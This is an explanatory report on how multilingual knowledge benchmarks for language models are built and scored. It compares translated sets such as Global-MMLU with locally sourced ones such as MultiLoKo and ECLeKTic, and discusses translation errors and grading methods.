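# Local knowledge benchmarks for language models: how questions are sourced in each language, and what the scores measure

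## What a multilingual knowledge benchmark is

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to test a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of examples. The model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Developers use these scores to compare models and track progress between versions. A multilingual benchmark has questions in several languages, which also prompts comparisons between languages. If a model scores far lower in Swahili than in English, for example, its developer will want to know why.

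The benchmarks in this report test a model's ability to answer from memory. The model receives only the question, with no documents or web search. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability parametric factuality, after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the model could use a search engine, the same questions would mostly test the search. FACTS Parametric, one part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), includes only questions whose answers are supported by Wikipedia. The model has therefore probably seen the fact in training, so a wrong answer suggests poor recall more than a fact missing from the training text.

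### MMLU and SimpleQA

Two English benchmarks supply the formats that others copy. The older is MMLU, which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced. It has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Some, such as US history and US foreign policy, are explicitly American, and others are implicitly so. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a sign against trespassing, drives up to a house and sets off an explosive charge that the owner has buried in the driveway. The model has to pick the option that correctly states whether the salesman can recover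 damages, which depends on legal precedent that differs from country to country.

The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, against an estimated 89.8% for human experts. Frontier models now routinely exceed 90%, as *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) notes, so the test no longer separates them. Some developers have stopped reporting it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Researchers still use MMLU in other languages, routinely machine-translating it into dozens of them and treating the results as if they had been written in those languages. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines this practice.

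*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions without answer options, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Each question needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, so writers could ask in which city or at which company Barack and Michelle Obama met, but not just where they met. Writers had to link to a web page that supported the answer. They also saw four attempts by OpenAI's own models and could keep a question only if at least one attempt was wrong. A second person then answered each question independently, and the team dropped it if the two answers disagreed. Wei and colleagues estimate the remaining error rate at around 3%.

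Haas and colleagues still found 119 questions in the set about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, probably because the writers' pay or targets rewarded quantity, and cut the set down to 1,000 questions. But the format spread to other languages. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) and *KoSimpleQA* (2025) apply it to Chinese and Korean, and *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 11 language groups.

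### Three ways of scoring

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to score. The researcher shows the model a question with its options, measures how likely the model is to produce A, B, C or D next, and counts the most probable letter as its answer. For closed commercial models, *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) instead let the model write freely and extracted the letter from its response. Neither method requires anyone to judge the wording of an answer, which is very convenient when the researcher cannot read the language.

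Models can score points on multiple-choice questions by guessing. With four options, guessing alone earns 25% on average, and a model that knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 44%, roughly GPT-3's score. Options also help a model that could not have produced the answer unaided. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked models about the same facts in both directions. A model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. The models did worse on the reversed questions when they had to write the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list.

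Exact match (EM) suits short written answers. A program counts the model's answer as right only if, after simple clean-up, it matches an entry in a list of accepted answers word for word. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), a benchmark of local questions in 31 languages, converts the answer to lower case and strips its punctuation. For chat models, which tend to wrap the answer in a sentence, it also removes words such as "answer". Annotators could add equivalents to the list, so that "four" counts as well as "4". Exact match takes little effort to run and anyone can repeat it, but it marks a right answer as wrong if its form is missing from the list. This presumably happens more often in languages where names change their endings with the grammar, or where a foreign name has several accepted spellings.

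The remaining method uses another model to grade the answers. In SimpleQA, a version of ChatGPT is given the question, the reference answer and the answer being tested, and marks the tested answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 of these grades and disagreed with two. Haas and colleagues found that harder cases were graded inconsistently, such as when a model gave an astronomer's working speed as 180 stars per hour and the reference answer was 200.

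"Not attempted" responses complicate scoring, because a model that declines to answer avoids being wrong. SimpleQA's summary score, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of two percentages, right answers out of all questions and right answers out of those attempted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 28.9% and 44.5%, which gives 2 × 28.9 × 44.5 / (28.9 + 44.5) = 35.0. GPT-4o attempted nearly every question, got 38.2% right and had an F-score of 38.4. The two models were therefore about nine points apart in right answers but only about three apart in F-score. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a results page from a research group that runs the test itself, uses a simpler measure instead of the harmonic mean. In August 2026 the group also began telling models in its prompt not to abstain, and retired the scores it had measured without that instruction.

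A grading model is appealing for multilingual benchmarks because it can recognise variants that exact match would reject. Chen and colleagues told theirs to accept aliases, spelling variants and transliterations as long as they clearly meant the same thing. But a grading model may not do this equally well in every language. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a study by Fu and Liu of five grading models across 25 languages, whose verdicts agreed only weakly, with a mean of about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was even lower in low-resource languages, which have little text to train on. Fu and Liu's tasks included translation and summaries, where quality is partly subjective, so checking a name against a reference answer should be easier.

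Few people have checked this, though. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) started from 650 papers on grading by models and found only 33 that dealt with multilingual or low-resource settings, many of which relied on a single grader. Chen and colleagues also used a single grader, Gemini-3.1-Pro, for their main results, and it was also the top-scoring model in their test. Its grading task was narrow enough that favouritism is unlikely to explain its top score, but a second grader from another company would be more reassuring.

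### Translated and locally sourced sets

Two invented examples show different ways to source a question in Swahili. An American wrote the first in English, and a translator put it into Swahili. It asks which amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a defendant the help of a lawyer. A Tanzanian wrote the second in Swahili. It asks which body sets the examination at the end of primary school in mainland Tanzania, and the answer is Baraza la Mitihani la Tanzania, the National Examinations Council of Tanzania (NECTA).

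A translated set consists of questions like the one about the Constitution, which people write in one language, usually English, and translators put into the others. Global-MMLU, for example, is a translation of MMLU into 42 languages. A locally sourced set consists of questions like the one about the examination, which people write or collect separately in each language from material that matters to its speakers. Examples include MultiLoKo and INCLUDE, which draws on exams in 44 languages. Both kinds of set can use the same format. INCLUDE is multiple choice, like MMLU, and Chinese SimpleQA keeps SimpleQA's format but has its own Chinese questions.

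The advantage of a translated set is that its questions are the same in every language. If a model names the right amendment in English and the wrong one in Swahili, the difference cannot come from the fact being tested. The drawback is that the questions may not suit every country. A pupil in Dodoma has little use for the Sixth Amendment, and a model could answer that question perfectly while knowing nothing about Tanzanian schools. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a model whose developers wrote their own factual tests for Russian, argues that what users need to know varies between countries, above all in history, geography and culture, and that translated English tests miss these differences.

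A locally sourced set covers local knowledge, but its questions have no parallel versions in other languages unless someone translates them. The query language is the language in which the model receives a question, and it can differ from the language the question was written in. For example, the Tanzanian question can also be asked in English.

### What a score can reflect

A model that gets the Tanzanian question wrong may have misread it. Language proficiency is how well a model understands and writes a language, apart from which facts it knows. A model with poor Swahili will lose points on Swahili questions about both Tanzanian schools and the US Constitution.

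The model may also not have stored the fact. This is hard to establish, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the fact is missing or the model failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original text up to the point where the answer appears, then either having it complete the text or asking it a question. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25–33% of them in ordinary questions unless they reasoned first. Those facts came from Wikipedia, and the share stored may not be as high for facts that appear on only a few Tanzanian websites.

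Whether a model can produce a fact it has learned, here called knowledge access, may also depend on the language of the question. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, give the example of the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer, Tobias Meister, appears often on German web pages and rarely in other languages, so a model may answer correctly in German and fail in Hindi. To test this, they wrote questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, then translated the questions into the other 11. When Gemini 2.0 Pro answered a question correctly in the original language, it also answered correctly in another language 65% of the time.

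Proficiency in a language is easy to confuse with access to facts in that language. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, put the same quiz questions to 30 models in six European languages, found that scores differed between languages, and suggested that access to facts depends on the language. Weaker reading of some of the languages could produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may understand English better and still recall a local fact more readily in the local language. The raw difference between the two scores then shows only which effect was larger.

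Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, which depends partly on how they were selected. SimpleQA excluded every question that all four attempts answered correctly, so GPT-4o's 38.2% is not the share it knew of any natural body of facts. Chen and colleagues flagged questions for possible revision or replacement when test models answered them correctly in more than three of five tries. A translated set covers the same facts in every language, although a fact that is widely written about in one language may be obscure in another. Local questions cover different facts in each language, so the Swahili questions may simply be harder than the Korean ones.

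Finally, exact match can mark a correct answer wrong, for example when the model answers "NECTA" and the list of accepted answers contains only the full name. Scoring alone can make a result unusable. On *MultiLoKo*'s English questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8, against an average of 26.9 over all 31 languages, because Hupkes and Bogoychev could not get it to answer in English in a form their program could parse. They left the model out of their comparisons between query languages.

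*Beyond translation*, a news article from EPFL, the Swiss university whose researchers led the work on INCLUDE, gives a hypothetical example of what worries the makers of local benchmarks. Someone asks a chatbot in Greek about local traffic rules, and it replies in fluent Greek with an answer based on UK law. The model's Greek is good enough, but it may not have learned the Greek rule, or it may have learned it and recalled the British one more easily. A translated question about American law would not have exposed the problem in either case.

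Benchmark makers disagree about which of these influences to hold fixed. Some prefer to translate one set of questions into every language, so that only the language and the translation can cause a difference between two scores. Others prefer to source questions separately in each language, because a translated set leaves out much of the knowledge that speakers of each language need from a model. Still others prefer to source questions locally and then translate them, so that they can ask about the same local fact in more than one language.

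## The case for translating one set of questions

The main reason to translate one set of questions is to compare languages fairly, by testing the same facts in each. Unlike with separately sourced questions, a developer can list every question that the model answered correctly in English but missed in Yoruba and look for a pattern, for example that most of them contain technical terms.

Parallel questions also make the comparison more precise. Suppose a model scores 80% in English and 75% in Yoruba, on 1,000 questions in each. If the questions differ between the languages, the five-point difference has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, because luck in the choice of questions affects each score separately. If the questions are the same, and the model gets 70 of them right only in English and 20 right only in Yoruba, the margin shrinks to about 1.8 points. A benchmark with separately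 sourced questions would need about 4,000 questions per language to match that.

Translation is also cheaper than writing new questions. For MultiLoKo, native speakers had to write, review and answer 500 questions in every language, while translation software can process a whole benchmark without new writers. *XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026), a 24-language benchmark made from a set of English questions, puts the price of translation at a fraction of what collecting natural data would cost. The saving matters most for languages such as Igbo and Chichewa, for which few organisations will pay to have thousands of new questions written. If the original has a good balance of subjects, every translation has the same balance.

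Much of what people want from a model doesn't depend on where they live. A nurse in Ibadan who asks about a drug interaction needs the same answer as a nurse in Ohio. Someone who wants to know whether a model can teach chemistry in Yoruba will learn more from translated chemistry questions than from questions about Nigerian musicians.

### MMMLU, MMLU-ProX and Global-MMLU

The best-known translated sets all derive from MMLU. In 2024, OpenAI released MMMLU, which contains MMLU's 14,042 test questions translated by professionals into 14 languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Swahili and Yoruba. Developers still use MMMLU widely. LLM Stats' *MMMLU*, a web page that collects scores, lists 45 models, including some from Anthropic and Google.

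MMLU-ProX (2025) starts from MMLU-Pro, a harder English version of MMLU with up to ten options per question instead of four. Language models translated the questions, and experts checked the results. The benchmark has 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages.

Global-MMLU covers the most languages of the three. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025), in *Global MMLU*, ran MMLU's test questions through Google Translate into 41 languages, which makes 42 versions with the English original and 589,764 questions in all. People then improved part of the result:

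| Languages | Source of the translation |
|---|---|
| 10, including Chinese, Swahili and Yoruba | MMMLU's professional translators |
| 4 (Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish) | Google Translate, with corrections by paid professionals |
| 11 | Google Translate, with corrections by volunteers who speak the language |
| 16 | Google Translate alone |

The professionals edited 789 questions per language and the volunteers edited 362, so most of the text in those 15 languages is still unedited Google Translate output. Singh and colleagues chose Google Translate over a language model partly because language models tend to favour text they generated themselves, so a test translated by GPT-4 might give GPT-4 an advantage.

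Anthropic still reports Global-MMLU scores. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document on testing that accompanies a new model, it reported an average of 94.0%, against 93.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 92.5% for Claude Opus 5. The card had one other multilingual result, 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. The card for Claude Fable 5 also had a score of 90.5% on INCLUDE, according to a commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* thread. Global-MMLU scores are now so high and so close together that the average can hardly separate one strong model from the next. The average can also hide weak results in some languages, since a model could average 94% over 42 languages and still score in the 80s in several.

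### Which questions depend on culture

Singh and colleagues also checked how much of MMLU is independent of place. They drew 50 English questions from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and had 200 annotators review them. The annotators marked whether a correct answer required cultural knowledge (a group's customs, beliefs or art), geographic knowledge of a particular region, or knowledge of an English dialect. A question counted as culturally sensitive if the majority found that it needed any of these, and as culturally agnostic otherwise. For instance, a question about voting behaviour in the United States needed regional knowledge, and one about the costs of a "Mom & Pop"-owned business needed dialect knowledge. Singh and colleagues applied the same labels to these questions in the other 41 languages.

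By this count, 792 of the sampled questions, or 28%, were culturally sensitive. The share in the whole test is probably a little higher, because the sample took 50 questions from every subject and so underrepresents the humanities, where 68% of the sampled questions were sensitive. Professional law, one of the humanities subjects, has more than 1,500 questions in the full test.

More than 80% of the questions in philosophy, US history, and government and politics were sensitive, but only 30 of the 950 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were. Clinical knowledge, computer security and econometrics had none. This is good evidence that much knowledge is not local.

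The sensitive questions, however, mostly concern North America and Europe. About two thirds of them needed geographic knowledge, and 64.5% of the region tags were for North America and 20.4% for Europe. Among the questions tagged with a culture, 86.5% were about Western culture, and nearly three quarters of those required knowledge of the United States. South Asian culture accounted for 4.0%, East Asian for 3.1% and Middle Eastern for 2.7%.

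Singh and colleagues then tested whether the labels affect which model looks best. They ranked 14 models in each language on all the labelled questions, then on the agnostic and the sensitive ones separately. Compared with the ranking on all questions, the moves of all 14 models in a language added up to an average of 3.7 places on the agnostic questions and 7.3 on the sensitive ones. That is about half a place per model on the sensitive questions. Chinese was one of the more volatile languages. Twelve of the 14 models moved, nine of them by a single place, and the largest move was a fall of three places by Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

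Culture may not fully explain even these modest shifts. Agnostic questions make up 72% of the full sample, so the ranking on them was bound to resemble the ranking on the whole. The subjects also differ, with science and mathematics accounting for a third of the sample but only 2.9% of the sensitive questions. One or both of the Qwen 2.5 models tested fell in the ranking on the sensitive questions in 15 of the 16 languages with human translations, including English. Qwen models are comparatively good at mathematics, so they may have fallen because the sensitive questions include little of it, rather than because they knew less about America.

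A smaller version, Global-MMLU Lite, deals with this problem by taking 200 sensitive and 200 agnostic questions per language from the same subjects, in 15 languages. Models had scored higher on the sensitive questions in the full version, but in the Lite version they scored lower on them, and their scores varied more from language to language. Culture seems to make questions harder once the subjects are balanced. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the two groups separately, but Anthropic gave a single average.

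### How translation changes a question

Translation often changes a question, but the arguments above depend on the question staying the same. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied five English benchmarks, including MMLU, that the translation service DeepL had translated into 20 official EU languages. In a French MMLU item, the answer "Wrong", a moral judgment, became "Faux", which means that a statement is false. A Danish science question about stopping distance became one about stopping time. In a Slovenian arithmetic problem, feet became metres, which invalidated the calculation. In each case, a model had solved the English original but failed on the translation.

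To estimate how much such errors affect scores, Thellmann and colleagues had four language models mark mistakes in the translations. They compared questions with and without mistakes, controlling for whether the model being tested had answered the English version correctly and for faults already in the English. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 percentage points lower on questions with translation errors. This estimate is rough, because even the best of the four models, GPT-5.2, agreed only moderately with professional translators about where the errors were (0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect). When they removed the estimated effect of the errors, the tested models' scores changed more than their ranking.

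Translation can also make a question easier. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, point out that in languages with grammatical gender the form of a word can give away the answer. In an invented example, a model has to complete the sentence "The organ that filters blood to make urine is the" with kidney, bladder, spleen or skin. In English every option fits grammatically. A literal French translation ends in "est le", which needs a masculine noun, and "rein" (kidney) is the only masculine option, so a model could answer correctly from French grammar without knowing any anatomy.

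The same mechanism can also lower a model's score. Yukhymenko and colleagues found that Global-MMLU's questions and answer options were translated separately, which led to grammatical mismatches in languages such as Ukrainian. If the translator chooses a feminine word for the correct option when the question calls for a masculine one, the right answer will look wrong. Thellmann and colleagues cite work by Choenni and others in which machine-translated tests overstated what models could do, especially in languages with little training text. Because translation errors can raise or lower scores, adding a few points to every translated score would not correct for them.

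Professionally translated tests can also contain errors. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) used the same MMMLU questions in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. The release has no shared question numbers, so they matched the versions by position within each subject. Before drawing their sample, they excluded 238 of the 14,042 rows. Nearly all of these were MMLU's 237 high-school world history questions, which they dropped because the translated rows did not line up with the English ones. They also dropped any row whose correct answer had a different letter in another language. The exclusions are under 2% of the test, but a researcher who compared languages row by row without checking would have matched unrelated history questions.

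Yeom and colleagues then read some of the remaining questions and found worse problems. Of 144 question versions from MMMLU, 38 had major defects, and in 23 of those the options no longer matched the English ones. The sample is small, and only one reviewer rated each version. But if around a quarter of the versions are defective, a large part of the difference between two languages' scores could come from the test. The ten small open models in the study scored almost 20 points lower on MMMLU's Hindi questions than on its English ones, and scoring by option letter cannot separate the models' mistakes from translation errors.

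Exact match may also reject more of the correct written answers after translation. Barati and colleagues note that a name may be transliterated one way in the question and another way elsewhere, and that alternative forms of an answer may be lost in translation.

### Human and machine translation compared

Hupkes and Bogoychev measured how much the choice of translator matters. They had people translate MultiLoKo's questions, ran the same questions through Google Translate, and gave both versions to 11 models. Every model's average score was lower on the machine translations, by 2% to 34% of its score on the human ones. Llama 3.1 405B lost the most in absolute terms, 5.8 points. Models that were better at carrying knowledge from one language to another did not lose substantially less. Hupkes and Bogoychev therefore suspect that the main cause is poor translation, which may have made some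 questions unanswerable.

The order of the models hardly changed. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 means an identical order, and differed only by three swaps between neighbours whose scores had been statistically indistinguishable. On this evidence, a machine translation is good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one. But the 11 models' average scores on the locally sourced questions ranged from under 3% to 34%, so their order could stay the same despite a lot of noise. It is less clear that a machine translation would correctly rank two leading models that differ by a single point.

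Scores in individual languages changed much more, by up to 12 points averaged over the models, depending on whether a person or Google had translated the questions. The differences were larger still for single models. GPT-4o, for example, scored 21.6 points lower with machine translation in one language and 6 points higher in another. On average, the models did better on Google's version in Russian, Swedish and Urdu. A developer who used the machine translations to decide which languages to improve first could easily have picked the wrong ones.

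### What better translation can and cannot repair

Defenders of translation can reply that these faults come from older tools. Global-MMLU and MultiLoKo used Google Translate, and the European benchmarks used DeepL. Yukhymenko and colleagues argue that current language models translate better than either, and that a model can also follow instructions on how to translate. For example, it can translate a question together with its options so that their grammar agrees. In the French example above, it could recast the unfinished sentence as "Which organ filters blood?", which would remove the article that gives away the answer.

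Yukhymenko and colleagues built a translation pipeline on this idea and used it to translate MMLU and three other benchmarks into eight languages of Eastern and Southern Europe. In the pipeline's most thorough version, a model first writes several translations of an item. A judge model then ranks them against a list of criteria, such as whether the translation keeps the idea of the original question. Judge models tend to favour whichever candidate comes first, so the pipeline repeats the ranking until each candidate has appeared once in every position. Finally, the judge corrects remaining errors in the winner. The resulting translations scored higher than existing ones, both when compared with reference translations and when rated by a model.

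The audit by Yeom and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Besides MMMLU, they checked two sets of short questions that Claude Opus 4.7 had translated. Each had one major defect in 144 versions, compared with 38 for MMMLU. The comparison somewhat favors the two sets, because Yeom and colleagues had already corrected them and short questions without options leave less room for error. Still, a recent model with a human check produced a test with far fewer major defects than the professional translation that the field has relied on since 2024.

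Automatic checks can also show where human effort would help most. In the European benchmarks, *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) found the most mistranslation in HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning by asking the model to pick the best ending for a passage, and the least in ARC, a set of school science questions. It also found lower quality in longer texts.

The repair is least certain in the languages that need it most. *BabelArena* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI agents, includes an audit of 200 translated texts in each of 23 languages. The average quality was 4.28 out of 5 in languages with plenty of training text, 4.02 in the middle group and 3.91 in the languages with the least. But human experts graded only the first group. GPT-5.6-Sol graded the texts in the other 16 languages, and a model that is weak in a language may miss errors that are obvious to a native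 speaker.

Even a perfect translation cannot add content that the original lacks. MMLU has no question about who sets Tanzania's primary-school examination, so none of its translations can have one. Better tools would turn the question about American voters into excellent Swahili, but it would still be about American voters. A translator could replace them with Tanzanian voters, but then the Swahili and English questions would ask about different facts, and the comparison between languages, which was the reason to translate, would be lost. Leaving out the culturally sensitive questions removes those about American law and politics without adding any about Tanzania's. Singh and colleagues say that Global-MMLU keeps MMLU's English-centred questions and adds no new ones about other cultures.

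## The case for local questions, and how they are made from Wikipedia

Hupkes and Bogoychev, who released MultiLoKo in April 2025, see the lack of local content as the main fault of translated tests. They write that "translated data may be multilingual on the surface, it is not in its content".

Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot in Sweden, and its model scores 90% on a Swedish translation of MMLU. The model could have learned the chemistry on that test from English text, which is far more plentiful, but much of what Swedes know about Sweden appears mainly in Swedish. A good chemistry score is therefore weak evidence that the model can answer questions about Swedish politicians, television or food.

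Some makers of translated sets accept this. Barati and colleagues write that their XHotpotQA "does not measure what speakers in each community naturally ask", and they warn against using its scores as a measure of cultural coverage. A defender of translation can still argue that a translated test would pick the right model, because a model that knows more chemistry probably knows more about Sweden too. MultiLoKo provides some data to test this, because Hupkes and Bogoychev also had its questions translated.

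Most multilingual testing nonetheless relies on translation. For *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 242 datasets from 51 benchmarks, covering all kinds of language tasks. Counting each language in each dataset once, they found that 56% of the material was translated from English, 36% was originally written in the language, and 8% was partly adapted. Europe and East Asia depended most on translation. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest share of original material, thanks to projects that wrote datasets for African languages from scratch.

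Hupkes and Bogoychev also looked at which multilingual scores developers had published for the models in the study. Google gave none for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Anthropic gave one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a translated set of school mathematics problems. Only Alibaba reported more than a handful for its model, Qwen2.5, including results on Indonesian exams.

Writing questions separately in each language does not by itself make them local. Two older benchmarks, MLQA and TyDi QA, sourced their data separately, but Hupkes and Bogoychev point out that neither deliberately looked for local topics. A question about YouTube that a Finn writes in Finnish is no more local than a translated one. MultiLoKo therefore starts by screening the topics.

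### Choosing the topics

MultiLoKo's 15,500 questions come from a procedure like SQuAD's, a 2016 English reading test with questions about Wikipedia passages. An invented topic can show how the procedure works. *Fyrvaktarna* ("The Lighthouse Keepers") is a Swedish television drama that ran for five seasons from 1988 and is unknown outside Sweden.

Hupkes and Bogoychev began with the 6,000 Wikipedia pages that readers of each language visited most between 2016 and 2021. They took a passage from each page by picking a word at random and extending the text in both directions until it reached 3,000 characters. That is roughly 500 words of Swedish, but much more content in Chinese, where one character is often a whole word. Suppose *Fyrvaktarna* is number 4,800 on the Swedish list, and its passage covers the scriptwriters and the audience figures but not the cast.

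Many of the most visited pages in any language are about world-famous people and companies. To remove these, annotators rated how local each passage was on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rating | How widely people know the topic | Examples from the instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only in one town, region or community | Local radio stations, small-town historical events | Keep |
| 2 | Mainly within a region or country | Provincial politicians, regional cuisine | Keep |
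| 3 | Across one country, but little abroad | Popular national media figures, major national companies | Keep |
| 4 | In several countries | Celebrities with some international reach | Drop |
| 5 | Worldwide | Cristiano Ronaldo, Apple | Drop |

The Swedish drama *Fyrvaktarna* is rated 3, so it stays in. The rule in the paper's main text, which the table follows, drops topics rated above 3, but the rule in its appendix drops those rated 3 or lower. The appendix must be a mistake, since its rule would remove *Fyrvaktarna* and keep global topics like Ronaldo and Apple in a test of local knowledge.

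The two filters require a page to be popular but its topic to be unknown abroad. The pages that pass are mostly about things that many people in one country know. A page about a village radio station would get a 1 for locality but would rarely be among the 6,000 most visited pages of a large Wikipedia. MultiLoKo therefore tests well-known local facts, and a model that does well on it may still know very little about any particular village.

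### Writing and checking the questions

A native speaker then reads the passage and writes a question about it. Suppose the passage says near the top that Karin Alm wrote the first three seasons of *Fyrvaktarna* and Bo Lindh the last two. Further down, it says that the storm episode in season four had the largest audience.

Each question must have one short, correct answer that a program can match, so the writer can't ask why viewers liked the series. "Who wrote the last two seasons?" has such an answer, but nobody could tell which series it meant without seeing the article. It may also be too easy, since the writer could have copied the answer from a single sentence, and Hupkes and Bogoychev wanted difficult questions that combine information from different parts of the text. "How often has Swedish television repeated *Fyrvaktarna*?" fails because the answer may be different next year. Hupkes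 and Bogoychev give the example of the runner Sifan Hassan. Writers could ask how many medals she won between 2018 and 2022, but not how many she has won.

The writer settles on "Who wrote the episode of the television series *Fyrvaktarna* that had the largest audience when it was first shown?" The answer is Bo Lindh. The writer also notes that the answer is a name and explains in a sentence or two how it follows from the passage, so others can check it.

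Hupkes and Bogoychev tried these rules with 50 questions per language before ordering another 500. In some languages, the great majority of the trial questions needed numerical reasoning, such as working out how many years passed between two events. They wanted to test knowledge more than reasoning, so they limited numerical questions to 10% and asked writers to avoid yes/no questions. In the finished set, names are the most common kind of answer, and the average answer is about two words long.

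The rule about combining information brings back some of the reasoning that the limit on numbers was meant to keep out. If a model recalls that Lindh wrote season four but not which episode had the most viewers, it gets no credit, so MultiLoKo scores probably understate how many single facts a model can recall.

Native speakers from a second company review every question. They check that it is local, clear and in the right language, that it makes sense without the article, and that the answer is unlikely to change soon. They also check that the list of accepted answers includes every reasonable form of the answer, such as "Dick Schoof" and "Prime Minister Dick Schoof". Reviewers can make small repairs, such as adding the words "the television series" if the writer left them out. Questions with bigger problems are removed.

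Two more people then answer each question using the passage, and afterwards see the writer's answer and explanation. If one of them wrote "Bo G. Lindh", that form can be added to the list. The question is discarded if one of them wrote "Karin Alm", because according to the passage she also approved every script, and still stands by that answer after reading the explanation, even if the other person agreed with the writer. It is also discarded if an ambiguity leads to a different answer.

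At least four people therefore handle each question, compared with two for most SimpleQA questions. Because the answerers have the passage, they confirm only that the answer follows from Wikipedia, not that Wikipedia is right. Hupkes and Bogoychev still found occasional mistakes in the finished data and fixed some of them. They warn that they were less likely to notice mistakes in languages they cannot read, so the data may be cleaner in some languages than in others.

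### The public half and the hidden half

Each language has 500 questions, split into two halves of 250. The development half, or dev split, has the questions from the more visited pages, and anyone who accepts the conditions of use can download it. The test half has the questions from the less visited pages, with a roughly similar mix of answer types, and Hupkes and Bogoychev keep it secret. The *Fyrvaktarna* question would probably be in the test half, since its page is far down the list.

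Secrecy matters because a model that has trained on a test's questions can repeat the answers. MultiLoKo would be especially easy to learn this way because every public question comes with its Wikipedia passage, a list of accepted answers and the writer's explanation. To get a score on the hidden half, developers must upload their model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and ask Hupkes and Bogoychev to run the test. Companies that don't release their models must contact them to arrange another way to be tested.

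The 11 models in the paper averaged 24 on the dev half and 21 on the test half. Hupkes and Bogoychev suggest that Wikipedia may not be the models' main source for these facts. They note that developers usually add Wikipedia to the training data as one complete copy, which includes rarely visited pages as well as popular ones. If models learned the facts mainly from that copy, popularity should make little difference. Popular topics also get more coverage in newspapers, fan sites and forums, which would explain the three-point gap. But Wikipedia could still be the main source for the obscure topics, and the questions in the two halves may differ in difficulty for other reasons, such as longer or better articles on popular topics.

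### Topics with an article in only one language

Goldman and colleagues at Google needed local topics for another purpose, to test whether knowledge carries over between languages. For their benchmark, ECLeKTic, they looked for facts that a model had probably read in only one language. They cared less about how many people were interested in the fact. One example, from a blog post about the benchmark, is the Sarwadharma inscription, a Javanese artefact from 1269 that has an article only in the Indonesian Wikipedia.

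Goldman and colleagues drew 100 articles from the July 2023 article list of each of 12 language editions of Wikipedia. Each article had at least 200 characters, at least 100 views in 2023 and no counterpart in the other 11 languages. The researchers used these criteria instead of asking annotators to rate how local a topic was, and a program can check all of them without understanding the text.

ECLeKTic's automatic test and MultiLoKo's rating accept different topics. A national politician little known abroad can get a 3 in MultiLoKo, but often has short articles in several Wikipedias, which would make the politician ineligible for ECLeKTic. An article about a rare beetle may exist only in German and so pass ECLeKTic's test, even though the beetle has nothing to do with Germany. Goldman and colleagues therefore had native speakers remove questions about science and general knowledge. ECLeKTic's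 topics can also be much more obscure, since 100 views a year is only about two a week.

Gemini, Google's own model, wrote ECLeKTic's questions from the first ten sentences of each article. It was told to ask for one concrete fact that the text states directly, which is the kind of question MultiLoKo's writers had to avoid. Human annotators then corrected the questions and added context that a foreigner would need. A Hebrew question about the TV show *Survivor* had to specify the Israeli version, and "Ambev" became "the Brazilian brewing company, Ambev". People also checked the machine translations into the other 11 languages, using English as a bridge between pairs such as Hebrew and Korean. They dropped questions that don't work in translation, such as those about what a word means.

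Of the 1,200 articles, 384 yielded a usable question. The number per language ranges from 16 for German to 64 for Hindi, so a single German question accounts for more than six percentage points of the score on German facts. The questions seem sound. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was given the original passage, it answered correctly in both languages 94.3% of the time, compared with 34.5% from memory.

ECLeKTic has two scores. Overall success is the share of cases in which the model answers correctly in both the original language and the other one. The transfer score is the same share, but leaves out questions the model got wrong in the original language. Gemini 2.0 Pro had a transfer score of 65%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google tested after the paper appeared, had a transfer score of 77.0% and an overall success of 52.6%.

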